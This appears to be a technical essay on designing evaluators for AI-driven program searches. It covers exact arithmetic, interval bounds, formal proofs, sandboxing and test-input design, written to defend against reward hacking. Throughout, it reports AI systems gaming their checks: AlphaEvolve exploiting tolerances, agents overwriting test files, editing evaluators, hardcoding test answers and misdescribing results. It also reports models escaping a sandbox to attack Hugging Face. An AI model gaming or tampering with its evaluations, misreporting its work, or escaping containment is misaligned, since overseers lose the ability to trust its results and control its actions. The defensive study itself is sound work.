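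Even the real gap is weak evidence of which system searches better. Georgiev and colleagues explain that they cut off the digits of their first published packing because the tables they wanted to beat gave only three decimals. Others then improved on that packing, and a brief later run of AlphaEvolve surpassed their improvements.

Records are easier to compare when everyone uses the same checking code. Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) includes that code for many of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried. In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Berthold, Kamp and colleagues ran it on packings found by general-purpose optimisation software, without a language model. For 32 circles they reached a sum of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. They rounded their sums down, so the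 printed figure never exceeds the actual sum. Published checking code can also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues corrected several typos in AlphaEvolve's evaluation function for a different problem, so their results for that problem are not comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

### Loopholes in the AlphaEvolve experiments

AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of Georgiev and colleagues' 67 problems and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve also found several weaknesses in the researchers' checks.

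The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at the same distance. An early check counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve then placed many corners almost on top of each other, so that their distances from any other corner were nearly identical. A smaller tolerance would not have helped, because the search could have moved the corners closer together.

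The final version of the score fixes the size of the polygon and divides the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Crowding the corners together still reduces the error, but it shrinks the divisor faster, so the score gets worse. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, but none with four.

In another problem, the evaluator had to compute integrals, which are areas under curves. It estimated them from the curve's height at a limited number of points, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a very irregular function, for which the estimate was wrong and the score impossibly high. In related problems, the researchers accepted only step functions, which are flat on intervals of fixed width. The area under a step function can be computed exactly by multiplying each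 height by the width and adding the results.

A third problem is to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width so that they all touch one another. Two nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, where numerical errors are large. The evaluator therefore counted only contacts inside a cube of side 100.

### Whole numbers and fractions

Rounding errors disappear if the evaluator works with whole numbers. In the example of the two touching circles, it can measure everything in tenths, so the centres are (2, 2) and (5, 6) and the radii are 2 and 3. Squaring both sides of the no-overlap rule removes the square root, so the evaluator checks that 3² + 4² is at least (2 + 3)². Both sides are 25, so it accepts the packing with no tolerance. Fractions also avoid rounding errors, because a program can store each one as a pair of whole numbers.

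The candidate has to return whole numbers or fractions for an exact check to work. Converting floating-point numbers to fractions afterwards doesn't help, because the stored value of 0.6 is slightly too small. The stored circles therefore overlap by a tiny amount, and an exact check correctly rejects them. The evaluator should shrink a floating-point packing first and then check it exactly.

A tolerance makes no sense for some conditions. Georgiev and colleagues searched for arrangements in which many points lie on many lines, and a point that is nearly on a line doesn't count. They allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept are fractions, so the evaluator can decide each case exactly. For example, the point (3, 1) lies on the line y = x/3 because 3 × 1 = 3. But some arrangements of points and lines can't be drawn on a whole-number grid, so the search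 can never find them.

Exact arithmetic is also slower, because the numbers keep growing. Multiplying two fractions with 16-digit denominators can give a 32-digit denominator, and a long calculation can produce denominators with hundreds of digits. For a problem about where certain functions last change sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used fractions. Floating point is risky here because large terms can cancel. In the usual format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, and an error like this can easily give a result the wrong sign.

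### Rounding an answer and checking it again

Many searches use numerical optimisers, which produce only approximate numbers. The evaluator can round these to simple exact values and check the rounded answer without a tolerance. Suppose the task is to find two numbers whose sum is 1 and whose product is 1/4. A candidate returns 0.4999998 and 0.5000003. The evaluator rounds both to 1/2 and confirms that 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the rounded answer is an exact solution.

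Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Each candidate program searched for a table of coefficients that specifies what to multiply and how to combine the results. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number and then tested whether the scheme was exactly right. This test consists of checking 4,096 equations between simple numbers, and if they all hold, the scheme works for every pair of 4-by-4 matrices.

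The second check is essential, because a tiny error doesn't guarantee that an exact solution is nearby. Suppose the task is to write x²y as a combination of as few cubes as possible. For any small number t,

((x + ty)³ − x³) / 3t = x²y + txy² + t²y³/3.

The left side uses only two cubes, and the unwanted terms on the right approach zero as t does, so a search can meet any tolerance above zero with two cubes. But writing x²y exactly takes three. Schemes for multiplying matrices can fail in the same way. One warning sign is that the coefficients, here 1/(3t), grow very large as the error shrinks.

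AlphaEvolve's result on kissing numbers also ended in an exact check. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, where the previous best was 592. During the search, the spheres had radius 1 and centres at distance 2 from the origin, and the evaluator added up how far each pair of centres fell short of being 2 apart. Georgiev and colleagues report that a total below about 10⁻²⁰ was small enough for them to prove that an exact arrangement exists.

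The proof that Novikov and colleagues published uses 593 points with whole-number coordinates. If the smallest distance between any two points is at least the largest distance from any point to the origin, then every two points are at least 60 degrees apart as seen from the origin, so spheres placed in those directions don't overlap. A three-dimensional example uses the 12 points that have two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the third equal to 0, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Each point's squared distance from the origin is 2, and so is the smallest squared distance between two points. This proves that 12 spheres fit, although many of them touch. For 593 points, the evaluator has to check 175,528 pairs, using only whole numbers.

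Some approximate answers have no convenient exact version. A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a set if its error was below 10⁻⁸, and for two degrees they found sets whose sizes improved on the published tables. They describe these only as high-precision candidates, because nobody has yet proved that an exact design lies close to each one.

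### Conditions that must hold everywhere

Even with exact arithmetic, an evaluator can miss a violation that lies between the points it tests. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The function x² − x + 0.249 passes because its smallest value at those points is 0.009, but at 0.5 it equals −0.001. Testing more points makes such a dip harder to hide but doesn't rule it out.

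A worst-case bound rules out a dip below zero between test points. Between 0 and 1, this function's slope is never steeper than 1. With test points 0.05 apart, every other point is within 0.025 of a tested one, so the function can't fall more than 0.025 below the nearest tested value. The evaluator should therefore accept a function only if every tested value is at least 0.025. The function x² − x + 0.3 passes because its smallest tested value is 0.05. A valid function that stays only just above zero would fail unless the evaluator used more test points.

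Georgiev and colleagues needed such a bound for a problem about networks. The task is to find the smallest possible density of triangles (three nodes all linked to each other) for each density of links. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's two densities as a point, joined the points with straight lines, and measured the area under the lines, with smaller areas scoring better. The search soon achieved a smaller area than the true answer allows.

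The error came from joining the points with straight lines. A network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, while one with two thirds of them must have a triangle density of at least 2/9. Halfway between these two points, a straight line gives 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve had spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the true curve as possible.

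The repaired evaluator used the known fact that the minimum never falls as links are added and never rises more than three times as fast as the link density. Each network therefore limits how high the curve can be on either side of it. Halfway between the two densities above, the resulting limit is 0.222, which is safe but much too high. With 100 well-placed networks, the limits come close to the curve, and AlphaEvolve converged on the right answer.

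The same caution worked for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor. The candidate supplies a path, and the evaluator cuts away every part of the shape that would hit a wall. If it checks only certain moments, the shape can pass through a wall between them. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues made each step of the path very small and counted only the cells of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, which is about 0.03 below their estimate of the true volume (1.84) but still above the estimated 1.77 of the best earlier design.

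### Interval arithmetic

Working out a slope limit by hand is difficult for complicated functions. Interval arithmetic lets the computer find bounds instead. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, and rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after every operation, so the true value always lies between them.

To test x² − x + 0.3 for all x from 0.4 to 0.6, the computer finds that x² lies between 0.16 and 0.36 and that −x lies between −0.6 and −0.4. Adding these and 0.3 gives a range from −0.14 to 0.26. The range includes negative numbers, so the test is inconclusive. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two appearances of x as if they could take different values.

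Cutting the stretch into smaller pieces solves the problem. From 0.48 to 0.52, the same steps give a range from 0.0104 to 0.0904, which is entirely positive. Twenty-five pieces of width 0.04 are enough to prove that the function is positive everywhere from 0 to 1. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables, since 25 pieces in each of six directions would make about 244 million boxes.

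An interval check can return "yes", "no" or "undecided", and the evaluator should treat "undecided" as a rejection. If two circles touch exactly, the computed range for the gap between them will usually include zero however precise the arithmetic is, so the circles in a packing still have to be shrunk before this check. For their spherical designs, Georgiev and colleagues suggest that interval arithmetic software such as the Arb library could prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

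### Formal proof

None of these methods covers a claim about infinitely many cases, such as all prime numbers. Such a claim needs a proof, which a proof assistant such as Lean can check. The author writes every step in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. For example, x² − x + 0.3 is positive for every x because it equals (x − 1/2)² + 1/20 and a square is never negative. Lean can check both statements, so no sampling is needed.

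Georgiev and colleagues took one AlphaEvolve result this far. The problem is to find the smallest possible Kakeya set, which is a set of points that contains a line in every direction. The points lie in a grid that wraps around at its edges and has a prime number p of positions along each side. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds small Kakeya sets for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

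The evaluator could test this program only on particular primes. Deep Think, another Google AI system, then proved that the sets have at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, or 53 of the grid's 125 points when p = 5. The researchers compared Deep Think's formulas with the sizes of actual sets for several primes. Finally, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the written argument into a Lean proof.

In four dimensions, the argument relied on more advanced mathematics, and AlphaProof couldn't formalise it. There was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes either, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. Even a formal proof guarantees only the statement that Lean was given, so someone still has to confirm that the statement describes the intended problem.

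### Smooth scores for the search, strict checks for the record

A smooth score, which gives partial credit for near misses, can guide a search better than a strict check. For the touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues measured how far each pair was from touching, and found that this made the search faster and more successful than counting the cylinders that touch. For seven cylinders, the total error fell to about 10⁻²³, small enough that they think a rigorous proof could follow. For eight, it stayed at 0.003, which suggests that no such arrangement exists but doesn't prove it.

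The strict check can run after the search ends, as it did for Nagda and colleagues' gadgets. During the search, the evaluator uses floating point with a small tolerance or a smooth penalty. A separate program then repairs the best outputs and checks them strictly before anyone announces a record.

For many tasks, the final check can keep the tolerance too. If a factory cuts discs from a metal sheet one metre wide, an overlap of a millionth of the width is a thousandth of a millimetre, probably less than the cutting tool's error. A tolerance is also harmless in a comparison if the scores differ by more than the tolerance could add. For 26 circles, a tolerance of 0.000001 could add about 0.000016, and the evaluator can report any smaller lead as a tie. A claim that an exact object exists, as with the 48 multiplications, needs a check with no tolerance.

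## Keeping the scoring code and the answers out of reach

Even an exact check can give a false score if the candidate can change what the check uses, as with the altered limit in the invented task of choosing numbers. A candidate could also fake its score by replacing the function that adds up the numbers or editing the file where the evaluator writes the score.

The correct answers need more protection than the scoring code because a candidate can fake a good score just by reading them. To fake a score through the scoring code, it has to change the code. The evaluator must therefore prevent candidates from changing the scoring code and from reading or changing the answers.

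### Inputs that the candidate can alter

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems for studying this behaviour. The collection includes evaluators with 26 kinds of deliberate weakness and a secure evaluator for comparison. In one of the weaknesses that are harder for language models to exploit, the evaluator passes some inputs to the candidate and then computes the expected answers from those same inputs, so the candidate can alter them first.

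Suppose the evaluator in the number task checks whether the candidate found the best possible total. It passes the list 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 to the candidate, receives a selection, then tries all 32 possible selections and compares the totals. Python, the usual language for these evaluators, gives the candidate's function the original list, not a copy. The candidate could replace every number with zero and return an empty selection. The evaluator would then correctly calculate that the best total for the altered list is 0, which matches the candidate's total, and accept the answer.

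The same fault can cause false rejections. An honest candidate might delete each number from the list after picking it, to avoid using it twice. If the candidate returns 12 and 7, the evaluator then looks for them in a list that contains only 9, 5 and 4.

Copying the list before the run protects against a candidate that changes the list by accident. It does little against deliberate tampering, because Python code can find and replace almost anything in its own process, including the copy and the evaluator's functions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of an OpenAI model that, during training, considered passing a test by reading one of the test's own variables. The evaluator therefore has to keep its copy where the candidate's code can't reach it.

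### The order of a sound run

A safer evaluator separates the run from the scoring:

```
evaluate(candidate):
    choose the inputs and keep a private copy
    create an empty workspace
    put the candidate and another copy of the inputs in it

    run the candidate in its own container,
        with no network and with limits on time and memory
    read its output as plain data, up to a fixed size
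    stop the container and everything still running in it

    start a clean copy of the evaluator in a new process
    return score(private inputs, output)
```

The evaluator keeps a private copy of the input list, so even if the candidate alters its own copy, the evaluator checks the answer against the numbers it originally chose.

The empty workspace stops one candidate from affecting the next. If candidates share a folder, one can leave a file of good answers that later ones load, and their scores then depend on the order the evaluator ran them in.

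Running the candidate in its own process protects the evaluator's memory, which the operating system keeps separate, but not its files, which another process under the same user account can usually open. A container also gives the candidate its own view of the file system, so the evaluator can leave the scoring code and the answers out of it. *SWE-Lancer*, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, lacked this protection. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, it stored its test files insecurely, so an AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) could overwrite them and pass every test.

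Cutting off the network matters when the answers are public. Rogero cites an audit in which the software company Cursor examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The files that come with a task can also contain a solution, so the evaluator's author has to search those too.

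Accepting only plain data keeps the candidate's code from entering the evaluator along with its answer. Loading a file saved with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, can run code, so an evaluator that loads a pickled answer may run the candidate's code. A text format such as JSON holds only numbers, text, true or false values, and simple collections of these. The checks on shape and finiteness are still necessary because Python's JSON reader accepts NaN by default.

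The exit status is an often overlooked weakness in evaluators that rely on tests. It is a number that a process returns when it ends, and zero normally means success. Because the candidate's process sets this number, an evaluator that treats zero as proof that every test passed is accepting a reported score.

Stopping the container ends any background process that the candidate started. Such a process could otherwise change the output file after the evaluator has checked it, or slow down the next candidate's run. A clean copy of the evaluator ensures that no earlier run has altered the scoring code. The copy must include the libraries that the scoring code loads, because a changed numerical library can also falsify a score.

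Some outputs must themselves be run before the evaluator can score them. If the task is to train a model that recognises images, for example, the raw output is a set of weights. The evaluator can run the model in another container that holds the test images but not their correct labels, then compare the model's predictions with the labels outside that container.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a search with this kind of separation, in which a language model writes programs that change its own weights. The programs run in a sandbox (a restricted environment) without network access and can read only the training and screening problems. The system grades each round's eight candidates on 500 other problems that the programs can't read, with four attempts at each problem. The model's own opinion of an edit doesn't affect whether the system accepts it.

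Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape. A virtual machine or a separate computer gives stronger protection. Rogero describes how OpenAI models broke out onto the internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking. Most candidate programs are far simpler than those agents, but an evaluator for agents that can run commands has to guard against such attempts. A full defence also needs more than separation, and one automated procedure for hardening evaluators arrived at six layers of protection.

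### Locking the evaluator and blocking the test data

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two of these protections separately and together. It gave agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10), and judging whether sentences are positive or negative (SST-2). In each task, the agent could edit the code in its workspace to improve the model's score on test data.

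Each run started with a fresh copy of the workspace. The agent proposed edits, and the system applied them, trained the model and evaluated it. The system recorded which files the code opened and whether the evaluation script had changed. It also computed a reported metric with the workspace's evaluation script, which the agent could edit, and a trusted metric with a reference script.

Atinafu and Cohen compared four sets of access rules. In the first, the agent could edit the evaluator and the training code could read the test data. The second locked the evaluator, so the system ignored the agent's version and computed the score with clean code from outside the workspace. The third left the evaluator editable but blocked the training code from reading the test data. The fourth combined both protections.

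They then ran three kinds of agent under each set of rules. The first followed a script that attacked both the evaluator and the test data. The second was a harmless control that made no edits. The third consisted of ordinary agents instructed to improve the metric, with no suggestion to cheat. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how often ordinary agents compromised the evaluation in either way.

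| Access rules | Scripted attack on the evaluator | Scripted reading of test data | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks show that each protection blocks only one of the two kinds of cheating. An evaluator with perfect scoring code will still give a high score to a model that trained on the test answers, and hiding the answers doesn't help if the agent can rewrite the scoring formula. The 120 runs for each language model and set of rules add little to this result, because they repeated the same scripted attacks and so don't show how well the protections would work against other attacks.

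The harmless controls never triggered a false accusation in 960 runs. With everything open, however, the two metrics disagreed in 11 of 240 runs even though the agent had changed nothing, so an evaluator that treated every mismatch as cheating would have wrongly accused it. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive and counted a run as compromised only if there was also evidence of an altered evaluator or of access to test data.

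The 50% rate for ordinary agents is harder to interpret. It combines equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, called "naive" and "instruction", and Atinafu and Cohen don't report a rate for each. The rate was 50% for both language models. This result could occur if one design tampered in every run and the other in none, or if each tampered in half its runs. The figure may therefore reflect how one agent's software worked more than any general tendency of language models.

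They also count any edit to the evaluation script as an attempt, whatever the reason for the edit. Some of the tampering did affect results, since reported metrics were often well above the trusted ones when the evaluator was open. But under those rules the agent could also edit the reference script, which was in the workspace, so even the trusted metric was less protected than its name suggests.

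When the evaluator was locked, the system replaced the reported metric with the trusted one, so the two always agreed. Their agreement is not evidence that agents behaved better. Ordinary agents still tried to edit the evaluator in half of the runs, but their edits no longer affected the score.

The language models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, which are small and old by 2026 standards. Neither model's ordinary agents tried to read the test data, but they may just have been too weak to look for it. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

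Stronger models could also get past the file protection that Atinafu and Cohen used. It ran inside the training process, so it could miss files opened by other programs that process started. They recommend enforcing the rules through the operating system instead, as a container does. They did not test attacks that hide code in saved model files.

For the harmless control, both protections together added about 2% to the median running time. For ordinary agents, locking the evaluator added 25% to 31%, whether or not test data was also blocked. Blocking test data alone added only a few per cent. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger increase to the ordinary agents' extra rounds of evaluation, each of which needed more trusted checks. The 2% figure is probably the better guide for a program search that scores each candidate once.

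### Checks on the candidate's code

An evaluator can also inspect a candidate's code before running it. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page in the AlphaEvolve guide, recommends several such checks. They need few resources, but none of them can replace keeping the scoring code and the answers separate from the candidate's code.

One defense is a list of forbidden functions and modules, such as those that give access to the operating system or run text as code. The evaluator parses the candidate's code and rejects it if it uses any of them. This catches many crude attempts to cheat and some accidents. It can't catch everything, because a candidate can overwrite its input list with ordinary assignments, and common numerical libraries have their own functions for reading and writing files. The check also rejects some legitimate programs, such as one that uses a forbidden module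 only to find out how many processors it can use.

A second check confirms that the code outside the editable blocks is unchanged by comparing either its text or its parsed structure with the original. Comparing the structure ignores differences in spacing. Either comparison would catch a candidate whose code sets the limit to 1,000 instead of 20. But both examine the program before it runs, so a candidate that runs in the same process that holds the limit can leave the line that sets it intact and change the value in memory later.

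The guide also advises putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see, which makes it harder to target a particular weakness. AlphaEvolve's block-stacking program referred to the evaluator's tolerance by name, which it could not have done if the name had been hidden. But even if the file is left out of the prompt, the candidate program may still be able to read it when it runs. Programs can also find a loophole by chance, and the search loop will keep them because they score well.

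Hiding the scoring code can also hide rules that a model needs to solve the problem honestly. If the rule that each number may appear only once is in the scoring file and nowhere else, the model may write working programs that solve the wrong problem. The problem description should include every rule, even when the code that enforces it stays secret.

The guide describes two other checks on how the candidate runs. First, the evaluator can run it twice on the same input and require identical outputs. This catches programs that score well through random luck, but it would also reject legitimate methods that use random numbers, unless they start from a fixed seed. The second check treats a run that finishes in microseconds as a sign of a stored answer. That makes sense for a hard optimisation problem, but a legitimate program can choose from five numbers just as quickly, so a very short running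 time is a better reason to inspect a program than to reject it.

### Small edits and full rewrites

Restricting the language model to small edits also helps keep it away from fixed code. *Let the Barbarians In* reported less reward hacking with such edits. In one of its examples, a task called Prism, the program had to assign AI models to graphics processors without exceeding the processors' memory. When OpenEvolve could rewrite the whole file, it deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and carried on without the limit.

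In Cloudcast, a task about sending data between cloud providers at low cost, the model was supposed to improve only the function that finds a route. When allowed to rewrite the whole program, it produced one that left out part of the data and cut the cost by 90%. *Let the Barbarians In* does not report how often this kind of cheating occurred with full rewrites or with restricted edits, so the size of the benefit from restricting edits is unknown.

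Both programs succeeded because the evaluator relied on code or data that the model could rewrite. The evaluator would have rejected the Prism program, however the model had edited the file, if it had kept the memory limit in its own process and checked each placement against it. For Cloudcast, the evaluator could have checked that every piece of data arrived. An evaluator can also supply important parameters when the run starts, so that the candidate's file cannot set them.

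Protecting fixed blocks of code depends more on enforcing their boundaries than on limiting the size of edits. Poudel and colleagues found that OpenEvolve's mode for small edits did not enforce these boundaries, and the language model changed code that they had meant to lock. ShinkaEvolve allows full rewrites but, as Lange and colleagues describe, uses a program to keep the fixed blocks unchanged.

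Very small edits can also do damage. When Poudel and colleagues searched for ways to shrink a language model's working memory, one edit removed only the few characters that limited how much the program kept. They responded by checking the output more strictly. A program that selects individual items to keep must now return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none out of range. The evaluator marks any other output as invalid, so it can't be ranked as a good solution.

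*Let the Barbarians In* recommends starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more varied programs, after removing any code that the search doesn't need to change. This is reasonable advice for guiding a search. If the evaluator runs separately and checks the output fully, the choice between edits and rewrites can depend on which finds better programs.

### How often models tamper

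Telling a model not to cheat is simpler than any of these measures but has worked poorly. In June 2025, METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had reward hacked in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. It did so in almost every run of one task, which asked for a faster version of a training script.

METR also tried different instructions, and Rogero reprints the results. With the original prompt, the reward hacking rate was 80%. Adding "Please do not cheat" left it at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%.

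Newer results vary widely. Rogero cites METR's finding that in February and March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it gave no percentage. Neither result is an update of the RE-Bench figure, because the tasks and prompts differ.

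The results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show how much a measurement can depend on how cheating is counted. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR does not consider any of the three a reliable measure of the model's ability.

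By late 2026, there were signs that newer models cheated less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives tentative results from November, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still under development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5.

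Some of that improvement may depend on whether the model is told it is being tested. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, and in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. An evaluator that scores only the raw output would ignore such descriptions.

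These rates describe agents working on whole tasks, and the rate for single candidates in a program search may be much lower. Even if only one candidate in a thousand tampered with an exposed evaluator, a search with 5,000 candidates would produce about five such programs.

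## Choosing inputs so that stored answers and special cases fail

A candidate that can't reach the scoring code can still score well without solving the task if it already has the answers. It can get the answers in four ways. All four can produce correct outputs and therefore the same scores, but each needs a different check.

| Where the answer comes from | Example from the number-choosing task | What exposes it |
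|---|---|---|
| Stored in the program | It returns 9, 7, 4 whatever list it receives | A new list |
| Special code for the test inputs | It searches properly only if the list has five numbers | Lists of other lengths and kinds |
| Saved from an earlier call | It solves each list once, then returns the saved answer when the timer is running | A new list for every timed call |
| Copied from a published solution | It is somebody else's correct program | No list; the evaluator has to block the copying or find it in the record of the run |

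Even very crude stored answers and special cases can pass tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write wrong solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. It succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. For a task that required rewriting search queries, its solution was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. For another, it wrote a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

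The model was trying to cheat, so those results show what the tests allow. But Rajan also found special-case code in the published training data of a coding agent, including a program that examined the random number generator to detect whether a test was running and, if so, returned answers from a table. The program was included because it had passed its tests. Shetty and Jain (2025) had a language model review ordinary attempts to speed up real software. It classed 18% as reward hacks that passed the correctness tests, including programs that saved earlier results or suited only the test inputs.

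The practice is older than language models. Some compilers (programs that translate source code for a computer) check whether they are running a well-known benchmark and cheat if they are, according to *Benchmark detectors*, a Princeton University lecture slide.

A stored answer is legitimate if the task is to find one good object, such as a packing of 26 circles, as in AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches. Even a packing copied from a published table does no harm to a search for records, since it can only match the known record.

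### How many random inputs are enough

Suppose a candidate is right on a fraction q of all inputs, and the evaluator draws m test inputs independently and at random. The candidate passes all m tests with probability qᵐ. If it is right on 90% of inputs, it passes 50 tests with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If it is right on 99%, it passes the same 50 tests about 60% of the time, and the evaluator needs 459 tests to bring that probability below 1%.

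If a program handles a fraction q of inputs correctly, it takes about 4.6/(1 − q) random tests to bring its chance of passing them all below 1%. That is about 4,600 tests for a program that fails on one input in a thousand, and 4.6 million for one that fails on one in a million.

A search makes these odds worse because it tries so many programs. Out of 5,000 candidates that are each right on 90% of inputs, about 26 would pass 50 tests by luck. The loop would keep those 26, and they would go on passing if the evaluator always used the same 50 inputs. With 50 new inputs, the chance that none of them would pass again is about seven in eight. Rescoring only the best programs on new inputs therefore takes much less computation than testing every candidate thousands of times.

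The formula covers only inputs like the ones the evaluator draws. If every test list has five numbers, a candidate that works only on lists of five numbers has a q of 1, and no number of tests will expose it.

### Edge cases and changed distributions

Random inputs are also a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose a candidate for the number-choosing task fails only when every number in the list is above the limit and the right answer is an empty list. If one random list in 10,000 is like this, 459 random tests have less than a 5% chance of including one. A single hand-written test for this case will always find the error. Other lists worth including are an empty one, one with repeated numbers, one whose total exactly equals the limit, and one far longer than the rest.

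*CompoundingKernel* (2026) applies this idea to kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. Kernels from its search had to pass a benchmark's own correctness test on every input. A second check then ran them on new combinations of input sizes, sizes the benchmark never uses, and extreme values. Of the new best kernels that went through this check, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed. Without the second check, the failing kernels would have been at the top of the ranking.

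The kind of values matters as well as the size. Rajan describes a program that was supposed to draw random numbers from any suitable probability distribution. It went wrong on lopsided distributions, but the evaluator tested it only on the symmetrical bell curve, and more tests with that curve wouldn't have caught the error.

Some tasks have nearly the same answer for every input the evaluator can draw, so a stored constant passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found such tasks in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing kernels. One was to compute the mean of a softmax, which turns a list of n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n. Another was to subtract 2 from each input and replace negative results with zero, which always gives zero if the inputs are between 0 and 1. KernelBench also failed to vary the shapes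 and memory layout of its inputs, and its reported share of correct kernels was 31% too high.

Averages over large inputs cause a similar problem. The mean of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5, so if the test allows an error of 0.001, a program that ignores its input and returns 0.5 will almost always pass. The evaluator can prevent this by also choosing the upper end of the range at random. If the numbers lie between 0 and 3 in one test and between 0 and 8 in the next, the right answers are close to 1.5 and 4.

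In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR randomised the spread of the inputs and dropped 45 of 250 KernelBench tasks, including ones whose answers didn't depend on the input. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) removes a task if changing the random inputs changes the output by less than 0.01.

Held-out inputs from the same generator have the same gaps as the visible ones. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EVILGENIE* that held-out tests added little to what a language-model judge could detect.

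### Relations between outputs

The evaluator can recompute a candidate's total for a list of 50 numbers, but finding the best possible total usually takes too much computation. The evaluator can still catch some errors by running the candidate on two related lists and comparing the results.

In the original example, the numbers are 12, 9, 7, 5 and 4, the limit is 20, and the best total is 20. If the evaluator shuffles the list, the best total stays 20. If it multiplies every number and the limit by 3, the best total becomes 60. A program that has stored the answer for the original list will fail on the scaled one. If a program is meant to find the best total but returns 1,000 for a list of 50 numbers and 990 for the same list in another order, at least one answer is wrong, and the evaluator can detect this without having the correct total.

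*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces this method, known as metamorphic testing, to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the evaluator transforms an ordinary input, runs the program on both versions, and checks whether the outputs have the expected relation. The evaluator can use one relation to test the program on any number of random inputs.

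An incorrect relation makes the evaluator reject correct programs. With a limit of 16, the selections 12 + 4, 9 + 7 and 7 + 5 + 4 are all correct, so a good program may return a different one after the list is shuffled. The evaluator should therefore compare the totals, not the selections. Requiring equal totals is still too strict if the task asks only for a good total, because a fast approximate method may give a different total when the list is reordered. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that relations for optimisation problems can be derived mathematically and proved valid, whereas in most software testing people have to guess them.

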